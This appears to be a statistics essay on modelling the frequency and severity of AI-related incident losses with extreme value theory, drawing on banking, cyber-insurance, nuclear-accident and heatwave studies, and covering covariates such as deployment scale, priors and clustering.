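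A few losses can determine such estimates. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, consider a bank that must estimate the loss that only one in 1,000 exceeds. With 5,000 recorded losses, five freak events are enough to make a direct estimate meaningless, and fitting a generalized Pareto distribution by the standard method does not solve the problem. They use methods that limit the influence of any single loss. But an analyst can't be certain that a huge loss was a freak event, and if similar losses are to come, limiting its influence discards valuable evidence.

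### When the mean is infinite

The mean of the distribution is infinite when the tail index is 1 or below, which is the same as a shape ξ of 1 or above. Below a shape of 1, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which in the invented example is $5 million at a shape of 0.6 and $10 million at 0.8. Raising the shape from 0.8 to 1.0 makes the mean excess infinite but only halves the return period for a $100 million loss. Estimates of how often losses exceed a given size are therefore much more stable than estimates of the average loss.

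The average of data from such a distribution never stabilizes, because eventually a new loss exceeds all earlier losses combined. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of the 174 nuclear accidents that Wheatley and colleagues recorded. An insurer that based its premiums on the average loss before 2011 would have charged far too little.

Spreading risk can also make large losses more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that, for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, an insurer that holds shares of several risks is more likely to exceed any given loss than one that holds all of a single risk. With a tail index of 0.65, taking half of each of two such risks instead of all of one makes a very large loss about 27 percent more likely. The same step would halve the probability if the tail index were 2.

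No real loss is infinite, of course. Cirillo and Taleb therefore describe such data as apparently infinite-mean: the losses have an upper bound, but it is so remote that the record shows no sign of it. A bank worth $10 billion can't lose $15 billion of its own money. Their remedy takes a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *H* and replaces each loss *Y* with

Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation hardly changes losses far below *H* but stretches losses near *H* toward infinity. The analyst fits the generalized Pareto distribution to *Z* and then reverses the transformation, which gives a finite mean.

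That mean depends heavily on the bound. In the invented example with a tail index of 0.65, counting every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion gives a mean of about $35 million per incident. Raising the bound to $100 billion increases the mean to about $188 million, and the recorded incidents would give no basis for choosing between the two bounds. An insurer can use its policy limit, but a regulator concerned with harm to everyone has no such obvious figure.

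### One power law for small and large cyber events

Cyber insurance offers the closest existing test of whether small losses can be used to estimate the frequency of large ones. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) analyzed claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to pick out claims that belonged to events with several victims, and found four wrong labels in a manual check of 600 claims. They identified more than 150 events that cost less than $1 billion, which they call kittens, and four known catastrophes that cost more: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike.

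Insured losses stop at the policy limit, so the researchers measured size by the number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years for which they had fewer claims. This is only a rough measure of cost. The three largest events by number of victims were all catastrophes, but CDK Global ranked seventh, behind three cheaper events.

They fitted a power law and then simulated many datasets from it. A simulated dataset fitted worse than the real one 52.4 percent of the time, far above the 10 percent below which they would have rejected the power law. The tail index was 0.74, so each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper gives the exponent as 1.74 because it describes the probability density, and one formula prints 1.74 where 0.74 belongs, but the factor of 5.5 is correct.)

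Passing this test does not rule out other distributions. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cutoff at large sizes both fitted slightly better on average than the pure power law, though neither difference was significant. Both would make extreme events rarer. Henderson and colleagues chose the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

From that fit, they estimate that an event of about $200 billion, 100 times the size of MOVEit, will occur every 206 years on average. The standard deviation across 10,000 resampled versions of the data was 621 years. A few very long return periods evidently raise the average. Multiplying their estimate of 4.2 years for an event of MOVEit's size by the factor of 5.5 twice gives 127 years.

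Older events fit the extrapolation poorly. It implies an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, such an event would cost $10 billion, and a published catalog of cyber catastrophes lists nine that large between 1998 and 2026, where the extrapolation predicts one. If the extrapolation were right, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues answer that 82 percent of the catalog's losses fell between 1998 and 2004 and that victim counts are only a loose guide to dollar losses. Both points are reasonable, but the first means that the rate of large events changed, so a model with constant parameters fitted to either period would have failed in the other.

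### Whether the largest events come from the same process

Extending a fitted tail assumes that the unseen large events arise in the same way as the smaller ones. Nuclear power has a long enough record to check this. Wheatley and colleagues compared 44 nuclear accidents before 1980 with 59 after, all costing more than $20 million. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. Before 1980 the probability of a large loss fell exponentially with its size, while afterward it followed a power law with a tail index of 0.5 to 0.6. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to better safety and to fuller reporting of small events.

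The difference is large for Fukushima, which *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) estimates cost $170 billion. An analyst in 1980 who fitted an exponential distribution with the earlier median would have put the probability of a loss that large at practically zero. With a tail index of 0.55, about one in 145 accidents above $20 million would be that large.

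A test for a difference between the two periods gave a *p*-value of 0.015. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the researchers chose 1980 after seeing the change in the data. An earlier study, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), divided nuclear losses from 1957 to 2011 into five periods of 25 events and found the same power-law tail in each. But even if all 25 events in a period lie in the tail, an index of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.14, so the study could have missed a fairly large change. Wheatley and colleagues had more accidents to work with, and their finding seems to me more convincing.

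Even a heavy-tailed distribution may underestimate the probability of the largest accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* tests whether the largest nuclear accidents are too big for the Pareto distribution that fits the others, and concludes that they are "dragon kings", or outliers with a separate cause. The proposed cause is that a radiation release above a certain size becomes a runaway disaster. Wheatley and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they studied the same accidents and had radiation scores for only 33 of them.

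There is a plausible mechanism of this kind for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Most losses so far have come from one system harming one party, and they provide little information about a defect like that.

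Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. They contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames false statements by Google's AI search for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the severity distribution never changes. With a shape of 0.8, each doubling in the number of incidents raises the typical largest loss by about 74 percent. A few prominent cases are not enough to distinguish this effect from a real change in severity, which would require a conditioned model.

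### Abrupt changes of regime

A gradual change would at least leave some trace in recent losses. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system that changes abruptly. A control parameter *a*, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. While *a* is below a critical value *c*, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. When *a* rises above *c*, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant state, and the loss is large.

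Perrier's theorem states that, for large *y*,

P(loss > y) = P(a ≥ c + η(y))

where the offset η(*y*) shrinks to zero as *y* grows. If so, the probability of an enormous loss is almost the same as the probability of crossing the critical value. Keeping the parameter away from that value would then be enough to control the risk of catastrophe.

The derivation does not support this. In Perrier's main example, the loss grows as a power of the distance past the critical value, so a larger loss requires a larger offset, and η(*y*) grows instead of shrinking. The tail of the loss then depends on how the parameter is distributed far above *c*. If the parameter is normally distributed and the loss is proportional to the distance, the loss has a light tail.

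A heavy tail does follow if the loss is greatest just past the critical value *c* and falls with distance. Suppose the loss equals 1/(*a* − *c*) when *a* is above *c*. The loss then exceeds *y* only if *a* is less than 1/*y* above *c*, and for large *y* the probability of that is roughly proportional to 1/*y*. This is a power law with a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. But the probability of a loss greater than *y* still goes to zero as *y* grows, so it doesn't equal the probability of crossing *c*. Also, few real hazards are worst immediately past the point of failure.

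The model uses no data, and Perrier does not specify what the control parameter would be for a real AI system. But the model illustrates a serious problem for the peaks-over-threshold method. Every loss is zero while the control parameter is below its critical value, so no record from that period, however long, could be used to estimate the losses above the critical value.

### Borrowing a distribution from a similar process

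Where AI data are missing, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting from a process that resembles the AI system. For a warehouse robot that uses AI, the analyst might take the known distribution of picking times for conventional robots, *F*, and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εG(t)

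Here *G* is a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalized Pareto. Experts set ε and the shape of *G* by judgment, and the analyst revises both as data on the AI system arrive.

Perrier demonstrates the idea on a hypothetical delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages reduced the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17 to 5 percent but raised the average cost of the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 50 to 63 units. In another simulation, which moves the business between states such as normal operation and major failure, full use of AI made every reported measure worse. Perrier put the rare severe failures into the model by assumption, so neither result is evidence about AI. The simulations are mainly useful for showing that a system can improve in ordinary use while its worst outcomes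 get worse.

Banks have long borrowed loss data from one another, and Horbenko and colleagues describe the difficulties. Banks often can't tell whether a loss at one bank could happen at another, or how large it would be there. Shared databases may include only losses above a reporting threshold ($1 million in one database), so they overrepresent large losses. Studies of individual banks have found tails with a finite mean, while the mean of pooled data may be infinite. A tail estimated from pooled data can therefore be heavier than the tail of any contributing organization.

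The return period for a $100 million incident also depends on the choice of lookalike, ranging from 2.4 to 15 years across the tail indices for banking and cyber losses in the earlier table. New data would correct a poor choice only slowly. If extreme failures happen in 2 percent of uses, estimating a shape parameter of 0.8 to within 0.2 would take about 310 failures, or more than 15,000 uses. A warehouse robot might complete that many uses in weeks, but an analyst who borrowed a distribution for incidents that kill 50 people would have to rely on it for as long as the systems remained in use.

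## Letting the rate and size of incidents depend on indicators

Under the constant model, an insurer expects about 0.06 incidents a year costing more than $100 million, however much AI use grows. A conditioned model replaces at least one of the fixed parameters with a function of an indicator. Murphy-Barltrop and Wadsworth (2022), in *Modelling non-stationarity in asymptotically independent extremes*, trace the approach to a 1990 paper by Davison and Smith, who let the scale and shape of the generalized Pareto distribution depend on covariates. Later researchers did the same for the threshold. With a changing rate as well, the model becomes

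rate above x at time t = λₜ × (1 + ξₜ(x − uₜ)/σₜ)^(−1/ξₜ)

### The rate of incidents

The log-linear model for the rate of exceedances λ can include several covariates:

log λₜ = a + b log Eₜ + c zₜ

Here *E* is exposure and *z* is another indicator, such as a benchmark score. The coefficient *b* is the elasticity, the percentage change in the incident rate that goes with a one percent change in exposure. Each one-point rise in *z* multiplies the rate by e^c.

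Setting *b* to 1 assumes that risk per use does not depend on the amount of use. Log *E* is then an offset, meaning a term with a fixed coefficient, and *c* measures how risk per use changes with the benchmark score. Estimating *b* instead allows risk per use to fall as use spreads. But use and benchmark scores have risen together, so a short record rarely has enough data to estimate *b* and *c* separately.

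If use grows tenfold, the rate of $100 million incidents rises from 0.06 to about 0.6 a year with an elasticity of 1, but only to about 0.12 with an elasticity of 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. In the second case, the risk of each use falls to a fifth of its earlier level. An elasticity that low is plausible. Trout and colleagues report that public AI incidents roughly doubled while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2. However, that comparison includes incidents of every size, and if incidents became less likely to be reported, the figure would be lower even if harm had kept pace with use.

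Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-linear rate to the AI Incident Database's monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents, with time as the covariate. The rate rose by about 12 percent a year (95% interval roughly 3 to 22 percent), or 43.6 percent every 37 months or so. Counting incidents by report date instead of event date had given a declining trend, so even the sign of a coefficient can depend on how the analyst dates the incidents.

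### The size of incidents

An indicator can affect severity through the scale, again with a logarithm to keep the parameter positive:

log σₜ = d + g zₜ

*Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression* (2025) uses this form for market losses and argues that it makes the effect of each market indicator easy to interpret. *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates* gives an example closer to AI incidents. It finds that companies with more of certain weaknesses in their internal controls suffer more severe losses. An auditor can observe such weaknesses before a loss happens, so they could serve as leading indicators.

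The invented example starts with six incidents a year above $1 million, a scale of $2 million and a shape of 0.8. Doubling the scale multiplies the rate of $100 million incidents by about 2.3, even if the number above $1 million stays the same. The table shows the effects of this and other changes.

| Change | Rate above $100 million, per year | Return period for $100 million | Return period for $1 billion |
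|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 17 years | 300 years |
| Use grows tenfold, elasticity 1 | 0.59 | 1.7 years | 30 years |
| Use grows tenfold, elasticity 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.6 years | 150 years |
| Scale doubles | 0.14 | 7.4 years | 126 years |
| Shape rises to 1.0 | 0.12 | 8.4 years | 83 years |
| Use grows tenfold, elasticity 0.3, and scale doubles | 0.27 | 3.7 years | 63 years |

Doubling the frequency, doubling the scale and raising the shape to 1.0 have similar effects at $100 million. At $1 billion, raising the shape has a considerably larger effect than the other two changes.

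Whether an indicator seems to change the frequency of incidents or their severity depends partly on the threshold. Suppose a one-point rise in *z* doubles the scale above $1 million from $2 million to $4 million, without changing the rate of exceedances. Above $10 million, the same rise in *z* increases the scale by only 22 percent, from $9.2 million to $11.2 million, while the rate of exceedances rises from 0.89 to 1.66 a year. The effect on $100 million incidents is the same whichever threshold is used, but at the higher threshold it appears mostly as a change in frequency.

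The log-linear form also can't hold exactly at both thresholds. A second one-point rise would again double the scale above $1 million, but it would raise the scale above $10 million by 36 percent, compared with 22 percent for the first rise. *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations* (2016) proposes different formulas for the scale and shape, with coefficients that stay the same at every threshold. An analyst who keeps the simpler log-linear form should refit it at several thresholds and compare the resulting rates of very large losses rather than the coefficients, which are not comparable across thresholds.

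### Moving the threshold

A single threshold can exclude whole groups from the data. *Constant versus Covariate Dependent Threshold in the Peaks-Over Threshold Method* (2018) gives the example of survival after a diagnosis, where a threshold high enough for patients around 35 would exclude most patients over 75, including those who lived unusually long for their age. Similarly, a loss of $1 million may be ordinary for a large bank but extreme for a small clinic.

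One remedy is quantile regression, which estimates the level that a fixed share of observations, such as 5 percent, exceed at each value of the covariate. The *evgam* software (Youngman, 2020) can estimate thresholds this way and then fit smooth covariate effects to the excesses. However, *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) finds that using a fixed share may not give the best balance between bias and uncertainty.

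In *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026) compare a fixed threshold with a moving one, using a daily index of extreme heat for the summers from 1940 to 2025. They use logistic regression to estimate how the probability of exceeding the fixed threshold changes over time. The moving threshold rises with the climate so that the probability of exceeding it stays at 5 percent.

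Their appendix explains why an analyst must model the threshold and the exceedance probability together. For any value of the covariate *z*,

P(loss > x | z) = P(loss > u | z) × P(loss > x | loss > u, z)

This is an identity, so it holds for any model. The generalized Pareto distribution describes only the last factor. If *z* changes the scale, it will usually also change the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold. Meurer and colleagues call a model inconsistent if it varies the scale but holds that probability constant, although the probability could stay constant by coincidence, as it does in the "scale doubles" row of the table.

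Suppose instead that every AI incident costs twice as much. The six incidents a year that used to pass $1 million now pass $2 million, and their scale is $4 million. The rate above $100 million is then 0.137 a year. Keeping the threshold at $1 million should give the same rate above $100 million, but the analysis must then include incidents that used to cost between $500,000 and $1 million and now pass the threshold too. If the distribution also fits those smaller losses, the rate above $1 million rises from 6 to 7.9 a year and the scale rises to $3.2 million.

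Updating the scale but leaving the rate at 6 would give 0.103, a quarter too low. Raising the threshold to $2 million and also using the higher rate of 7.9 would count part of the change twice and give 0.181, a third too high.

Moving thresholds are harder to use for AI incidents than for weather. A thermometer gives one reading every day, so a constant exceedance probability means a constant expected number of exceedances. AI incidents happen at irregular times, and if the number recorded doubles while 5 percent still pass the threshold, the number of exceedances doubles too. The analyst therefore still needs a model for the rate. Quantile regression also requires data on losses below the threshold. If a database starts recording more small incidents, the level that 5 percent of incidents exceed will fall even though no incident has become less severe.

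### Why the shape usually stays constant

*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024), which models cyber losses, lets every parameter of the severity distribution depend on the company and the type of event. Most analysts are more cautious about letting the shape parameter vary. André, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia*, keep it constant because it is difficult to estimate, even with their 21,000 days of simulated weather data. *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis* (2022), which studies storm waves in the North Sea, says covariate effects are hardest to quantify for the shape and that a constant shape should be adequate in many cases.

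Suppose an analyst has 30 losses, 15 from years with a low indicator and 15 from years with a high one. With a shape near 0.8, the 95% margin for the difference in shape between the two groups is about ±1.3. A change in shape from 0.6 to 1.0, which multiplied the frequency of $1 billion incidents by 27 in the earlier example, would be well within that margin. The analyst would need about 2,500 losses to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2. The scale is easier to estimate, but even if both groups have the same shape, an analyst with 30 losses could detect a change in scale only if it were larger than about a factor of three.

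A changing shape is also dangerous to extrapolate. If the shape starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 for each point of the indicator, a two-point rise in the indicator makes the mean loss infinite.

Meurer and colleagues had enough data to let the shape parameter vary but found no clear reason to do so. With the moving threshold, the parameter was constant in the observed record for southern Europe. In climate simulations that include human emissions, it declined, and for most of the climate models it was negative after 2010, which would mean that heat extremes have an upper limit. The researchers suggest that this may be an artifact of the simulations.

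The shape of the distribution of AI losses could still change. The tail of nuclear accident costs became heavier after 1980, and a model with a constant shape would have missed that. The reason to hold the shape constant is that data are scarce, so it is sensible to repeat the forecast with several different values for the shape.

### A complete method from banking

*An Extreme Value Approach for Modeling Operational Risk Losses Depending on Covariates* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert, 2016) combines a changing rate and a changing severity distribution in one method. The paper applies the method to media-reported losses in the financial industry from causes such as fraud and failed systems.

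The method rests on the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed incidents are under given parameter values. For *n* incidents above a threshold over *T* years, with excesses *y*ᵢ, its logarithm is

log L = [Σ log λᵢ − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt] + Σ [−log σᵢ − (1 + 1/ξᵢ) log(1 + ξᵢyᵢ/σᵢ)]

where λᵢ, σᵢ and ξᵢ are the values that apply to incident *i*. The first bracket concerns timing. It is largest when the rate is high at the times when incidents happened and low otherwise. The remaining terms concern the size of the losses. If no coefficient appears in both parts, the analyst can fit each part separately. The timing part needs the indicator's value throughout the period, including the quiet years, while the severity part needs it only at the time of each incident.

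Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues did not want to assume that parameters change along straight lines. Hofert, Chavez-Demoulin and Embrechts (2014), in a talk with the same title, set out the details. The logarithm of the rate is the sum of a constant for each business line and a smooth curve over time:

log λ(x, t) = f(x) + h(t)

A sufficiently wiggly curve could follow every chance cluster of losses. To prevent this, the method subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood:

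γ ∫ h″(t)² dt

The second derivative h″ measures how sharply the curve bends. A straight line incurs no penalty, and a larger γ gives a smoother curve.

Errors in the estimated scale σ and shape ξ of the severity distribution are correlated, so the researchers replace σ with ν = log((1 + ξ)σ), which makes the errors approximately uncorrelated in large samples. An algorithm then improves the estimates of ξ, smooths them, does the same for ν, and repeats until the estimates converge.

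For the margins of error they use a bootstrap, which R Documentation's *Smooth Parameter Estimation and Bootstrapping of Generalized Pareto Distributions* describes. The losses come from different distributions, so the analyst can't simply shuffle them. Each excess is first converted into a residual:

rᵢ = (1/ξᵢ) log(1 + ξᵢyᵢ/σᵢ)

If the model is right, all the residuals follow the same exponential distribution. The software draws residuals at random from this set, converts them back into losses using the parameters for each date and business line, and refits the model. The spread of the estimates over many repetitions gives the intervals. These intervals leave out uncertainty about the threshold and the choice of model.

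The database held 1,387 events since 1980, of which 950 had a known loss. Hofert and colleagues set the threshold at the median loss of £11.02 million, leaving about 475 losses across ten business lines. They compared progressively more complex models and selected one in which the rate, the shape and ν all varied by business line. Over time, the rate followed a smooth curve, ν followed a straight line, and the shape stayed constant. The estimated shape implied an infinite mean in 80 percent of cases.

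A constant rate clearly did not fit these data. But Hofert and colleagues think the increase in recorded losses probably came from reporting bias, and a smooth curve over time combines changes in reporting with changes in real losses. The database also lacked the size of each company, a natural measure of exposure. The model therefore describes how recorded losses changed better than it explains why they changed.

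The method also needs far more data than the AI record contains. Even with 950 known losses, the researchers could not set the threshold high enough that only a tenth of losses exceeded it. The software's worked example uses 5,000 simulated losses, and according to its documentation, fits typically fail when samples are too small. Yoshida (2023), in *Asymptotic theory for extreme value generalized additive models*, proves that estimates of this general kind approach the best-fitting curves as the sample grows, but this does not show that they are accurate with 30 losses. For AI incidents, the data can probably support one or two straight-line effects at most.

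### From today's estimate to a forecast

A fitted model gives the incident rate for a known value of the indicator, but nobody yet knows next year's value.

An analyst can average over past conditions when they are a good guide to future ones. André and colleagues had to estimate the level that a simulated weather variable would exceed about once in 200 years across all conditions. They calculated the variable's distribution given each day's wind, season and other covariates, then averaged over all the days. Averaging over the past would not work for AI use, because next year's use may be higher than in any year on record.

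The analyst must instead average over a forecast of the indicator. Suppose the insurer thinks that use will grow 3-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold, with equal probability, and that the elasticity is 1. The middle scenario gives 0.59 incidents a year above $100 million, but the average across all three is 0.84, because the 30-fold scenario raises the average more than the 3-fold scenario lowers it. The chance of three or more such incidents in the year is 2 percent in the middle scenario and 9 percent when averaged across all three. An insurer that used only the middle scenario would hold too little money for a bad year.

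With an elasticity of 0.3, uncertainty about future use matters much less, and the expected rate is about 0.12 whether or not the insurer averages over the scenarios. But the elasticity is also uncertain. If use is sure to grow tenfold but elasticities of 0.3 and 1 are equally likely, the expected rate is 0.35.

If there is reason to expect incidents to lag the indicator by a year, an analyst can relate next year's incidents to this year's value and avoid forecasting the indicator. This works for one year ahead but not for two. The updated constant model is simpler and assumes that the latest fitted rate and severity will stay the same. It also needs no forecast of the indicator, but its estimates will be too low if AI use keeps growing and harm grows with it.

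Using time as the covariate still builds in an assumption about how the rate will change after the last observation. Hofert and colleagues model the logarithm of the rate with a natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line beyond the data. The forecast rate therefore grows or declines exponentially for as long as the forecast runs.

### Priors and pooling when events are few

Bayesian methods let an analyst add information from outside the record. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. For the elasticity, a prior is a compromise between fixing the value at 1 and estimating it with no guidance. For example, a normal prior with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.2 implies that a tenfold growth in use will probably multiply the rate by between 1.8 and 11.

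*The Quantification of Operational Risk* (2009) combines industry data, a bank's own losses and expert opinion to estimate the tail of the bank's losses. Industry data determine the prior for the tail index, and the bank's losses and the experts' estimates then update it.

The arithmetic is simple without expert opinion. Suppose a company has had five AI losses above $1 million, which suggest a tail index of 1.5. Industry data suggest an index of 1, and the analyst gives them the weight of 20 losses. The combined estimate is about 1.07. For a simple Pareto distribution starting at $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $100 million is 0.1 percent using the company's data alone and 0.7 percent using the combined estimate. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about the index raises the chance to 1.1 percent, because the heaviest plausible tails contribute most of the large losses.

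Pooling applies the same idea to several types of incident at once. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009) sets the tail index for each type of loss equal to a known constant times a risk profile. If the types share one profile, losses of every type help to estimate it. Hofert and colleagues' model instead pools information about growth, using the same curve over time for all ten business lines, although one had only 12 events and another had 226. Using a shared curve for AI would mean assuming that driverless car incidents and chatbot incidents grow at the same pace, which seems unlikely because use of the two grows at different rates.

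With few losses, even a vague prior can change the estimated return period. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco, 2026) uses a normal prior for the shape, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at 0.01 and 2. The 30 losses in the invented example give a shape estimate of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.33. Combining that estimate with this prior lowers the shape to about 0.71. If the scale stays at $2 million, the return period for a $100 million incident rises from 17 years to 26. The analyst should therefore report the result under several priors.

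### Incidents that come in clusters

The likelihood above assumes that incidents are independent given the indicators. Shared flaws and publicized attacks that inspire imitators violate this assumption by causing incidents to cluster. Clustering need not change the average number of incidents, but it makes both quiet years and very bad years more common than they would be under a Poisson process.

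Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues model both kinds of clustering in bank losses. Their rate for year *t* is

λₜ = exp(μ + αZₜ) + Σ η Nₛ e^(−κ(t−s))

where the sum runs over all earlier years *s*. *Z* is an unobserved level of stress that persists from year to year. The sum adds self-excitation, in which past incidents make new ones more likely: *N*ₛ is the number of incidents in year *s*, η is the strength of the effect and κ is how quickly it fades. In their simulation, each incident leads directly to an average of 0.46 later ones, which lead to others in turn. The total number of incidents is then about 1.9 times what it would be without self-excitation.

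Stress can also make incidents more severe. In a simpler version of the model, the scale is exp(μ′ + βZ), so bad years have both more losses and larger ones. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the average rate of $100 million incidents in the invented example would be about 28 percent higher than if the rate and scale varied by the same amounts independently. Because Z appears in both parts of the likelihood, the analyst can no longer fit them separately.

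The researchers tested their full model on 15 years of simulated data with about 925 losses. It recovered the shape parameter well, estimating 0.73 when the true value was 0.70. It could not determine how much self-excitation there was. The true value of η was 0.30, but the 94 percent interval ran from 0.00 to 0.53. Fifteen annual counts were too few to distinguish incidents that cause one another from incidents with a common cause. In AI incident records, one prominent incident may also lead journalists to look for similar ones, which would resemble self-excitation even if the incidents were independent.

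For the worst 0.005 percent of years, the full model's estimate of the average annual loss was 43 percent higher than the estimate from a model that treated frequency and severity as independent. This is weak evidence that banks underestimate their risk, because the researchers generated the data from the full model, which gave it an advantage. The estimate also averages only 50 of the million simulated years, and with tails this heavy, chance could easily move it by 15 percent or more.

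The one check on real AI incidents found little clustering. In Abraham and colleagues' monthly counts for autonomous vehicles, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, while in a Poisson process the two are equal. A negative binomial model, which allows for a larger variance, did not fit significantly better than a Poisson model. Correcting for clustering this weak would widen the margins of error by about 10 percent. But the check covered only one type of incident, and 57 percent of the months had no incidents and none had more than four.

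When clusters are stronger, analysts often keep only the largest event in each one. Meurer and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult when there is a trend, because a rising rate brings events closer together and changes which ones appear to form a cluster. In studying hot days in southern Europe, they instead modeled the dependence between consecutive days directly. This dependence seemed to strengthen over time when the threshold for a hot day was fixed, but it hardly changed when the threshold rose with the climate. AI incidents could show the same false pattern if use is growing, so an analyst should account for exposure before testing for clusters.

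## Deployment scale as an indicator

An AI system can cause harm each time it is used, and even a model with alarming test results causes no incidents if nobody runs it. The amount of use is therefore more directly linked to the number of incidents than any other indicator is.

Incidents rise in proportion to use (an elasticity of 1) only if new uses are as risky as old ones. They rise more slowly if developers fix the flaws that early users expose, or if growth comes mainly from harmless tasks. They rise faster if people start to trust the systems with riskier work, or if harm arises from interactions between systems. Ten AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little or no supervision) form 45 possible pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could interact harmfully.

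Some models assume an elasticity without estimating it from incident data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates competing AI providers, makes each provider's probability of an incident proportional to the square root of market size. If the market quadruples and a provider keeps its share, its probability doubles, up to a ceiling of 50 percent per round.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found a correlation of 0.73 between the miles that companies' self-driving test cars drove each month and the accidents they had. Accidents tended to rise with miles, but the correlation does not show whether doubling the miles would double the accidents, and it is based on only twelve accidents.

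### What each measure of use leaves out

For most AI systems there is no equivalent of the mile. The available measures capture different things:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | How widely people have adopted a product | How much each person uses it, and most business use |
| Messages | How often people use a chatbot | How much work each message starts, and how risky that work is |
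| Tokens (the fragments of text and other data that models process) | The volume of computation | The number of separate tasks |
| Business spending on access to models | Paid use by companies | Consumers, companies' in-house models and falling prices |
| Vehicle miles | Distance driven | Differences in roads, traffic and time of day |
| Agent hours | How long agents work | What the agents have permission to do |

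These measures can grow at very different speeds. Trout and colleagues point out that reasoning models may use orders of magnitude more tokens for small gains in performance, and that Google's token figures include the AI in every Google search. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than the number of tasks. Spending, by contrast, understates growth in use when token prices fall. If the price of a token halves while spending doubles, companies are buying four times as many tokens.

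Message counts have become less informative as agents have improved. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, or increases eightfold a year. One message can now start hours of work, with many more chances for error than a single answer. Counting agent hours would capture this, but an hour spent drafting text is much less dangerous than an hour with access to a company's bank account.

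When people run a tool on their own computers, no company can count the uses, so analysts need a proxy. For deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub favorites, discounted over time. For a narrowly defined harm, it is better to count only the relevant uses, as Mengesha and colleagues did with conversations about suicide.

### The incident-to-usage ratio

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. They could not find data for an absolute rate, so they asked whether incidents or use had grown faster from 2023 to 2025. They set each data series to 1 in 2023 and averaged the series into two indices.

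| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI: average of notices received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation actions on its own initiative, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic: average of banned accounts and reports to the same center | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
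| Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, from a George Washington University database | Tokens processed, across providers |
| | Business spending on access to frontier models, counted twice |

They counted business spending twice to balance the four measures that mainly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6 percent of its 2023 value. Leaving out any one series put that figure between 11.2 and 30.9 percent. Trout and colleagues also left out each possible pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. The exception was the variant without the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, in which the incident index rose to 145.8 times its 2023 level because the remaining company figures had little or no data for 2023.

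The 45 variants provide less support than their number suggests, because each reuses at least seven of the same nine series. The published figures also cannot be simple averages. Leaving out ChatGPT's weekly users raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, which could happen with a simple average only if that series were negative, and the same problem arises when the AI Incident Database is left out of the incident index. The treatment of missing 2023 values must therefore affect the results. The direction of the trend seems reliable, because business spending alone grew much faster than incidents in the database, but the 19.6 percent figure is not precise.

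Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual points are too few to establish a trend statistically. They also note that their incident index mixes harms that happened, attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and allegations in court. Company figures rise when a company invests in detection, even if misuse stays the same. Excluding OpenAI's bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024 also substantially affected the data, since it accounted for over 80 percent of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

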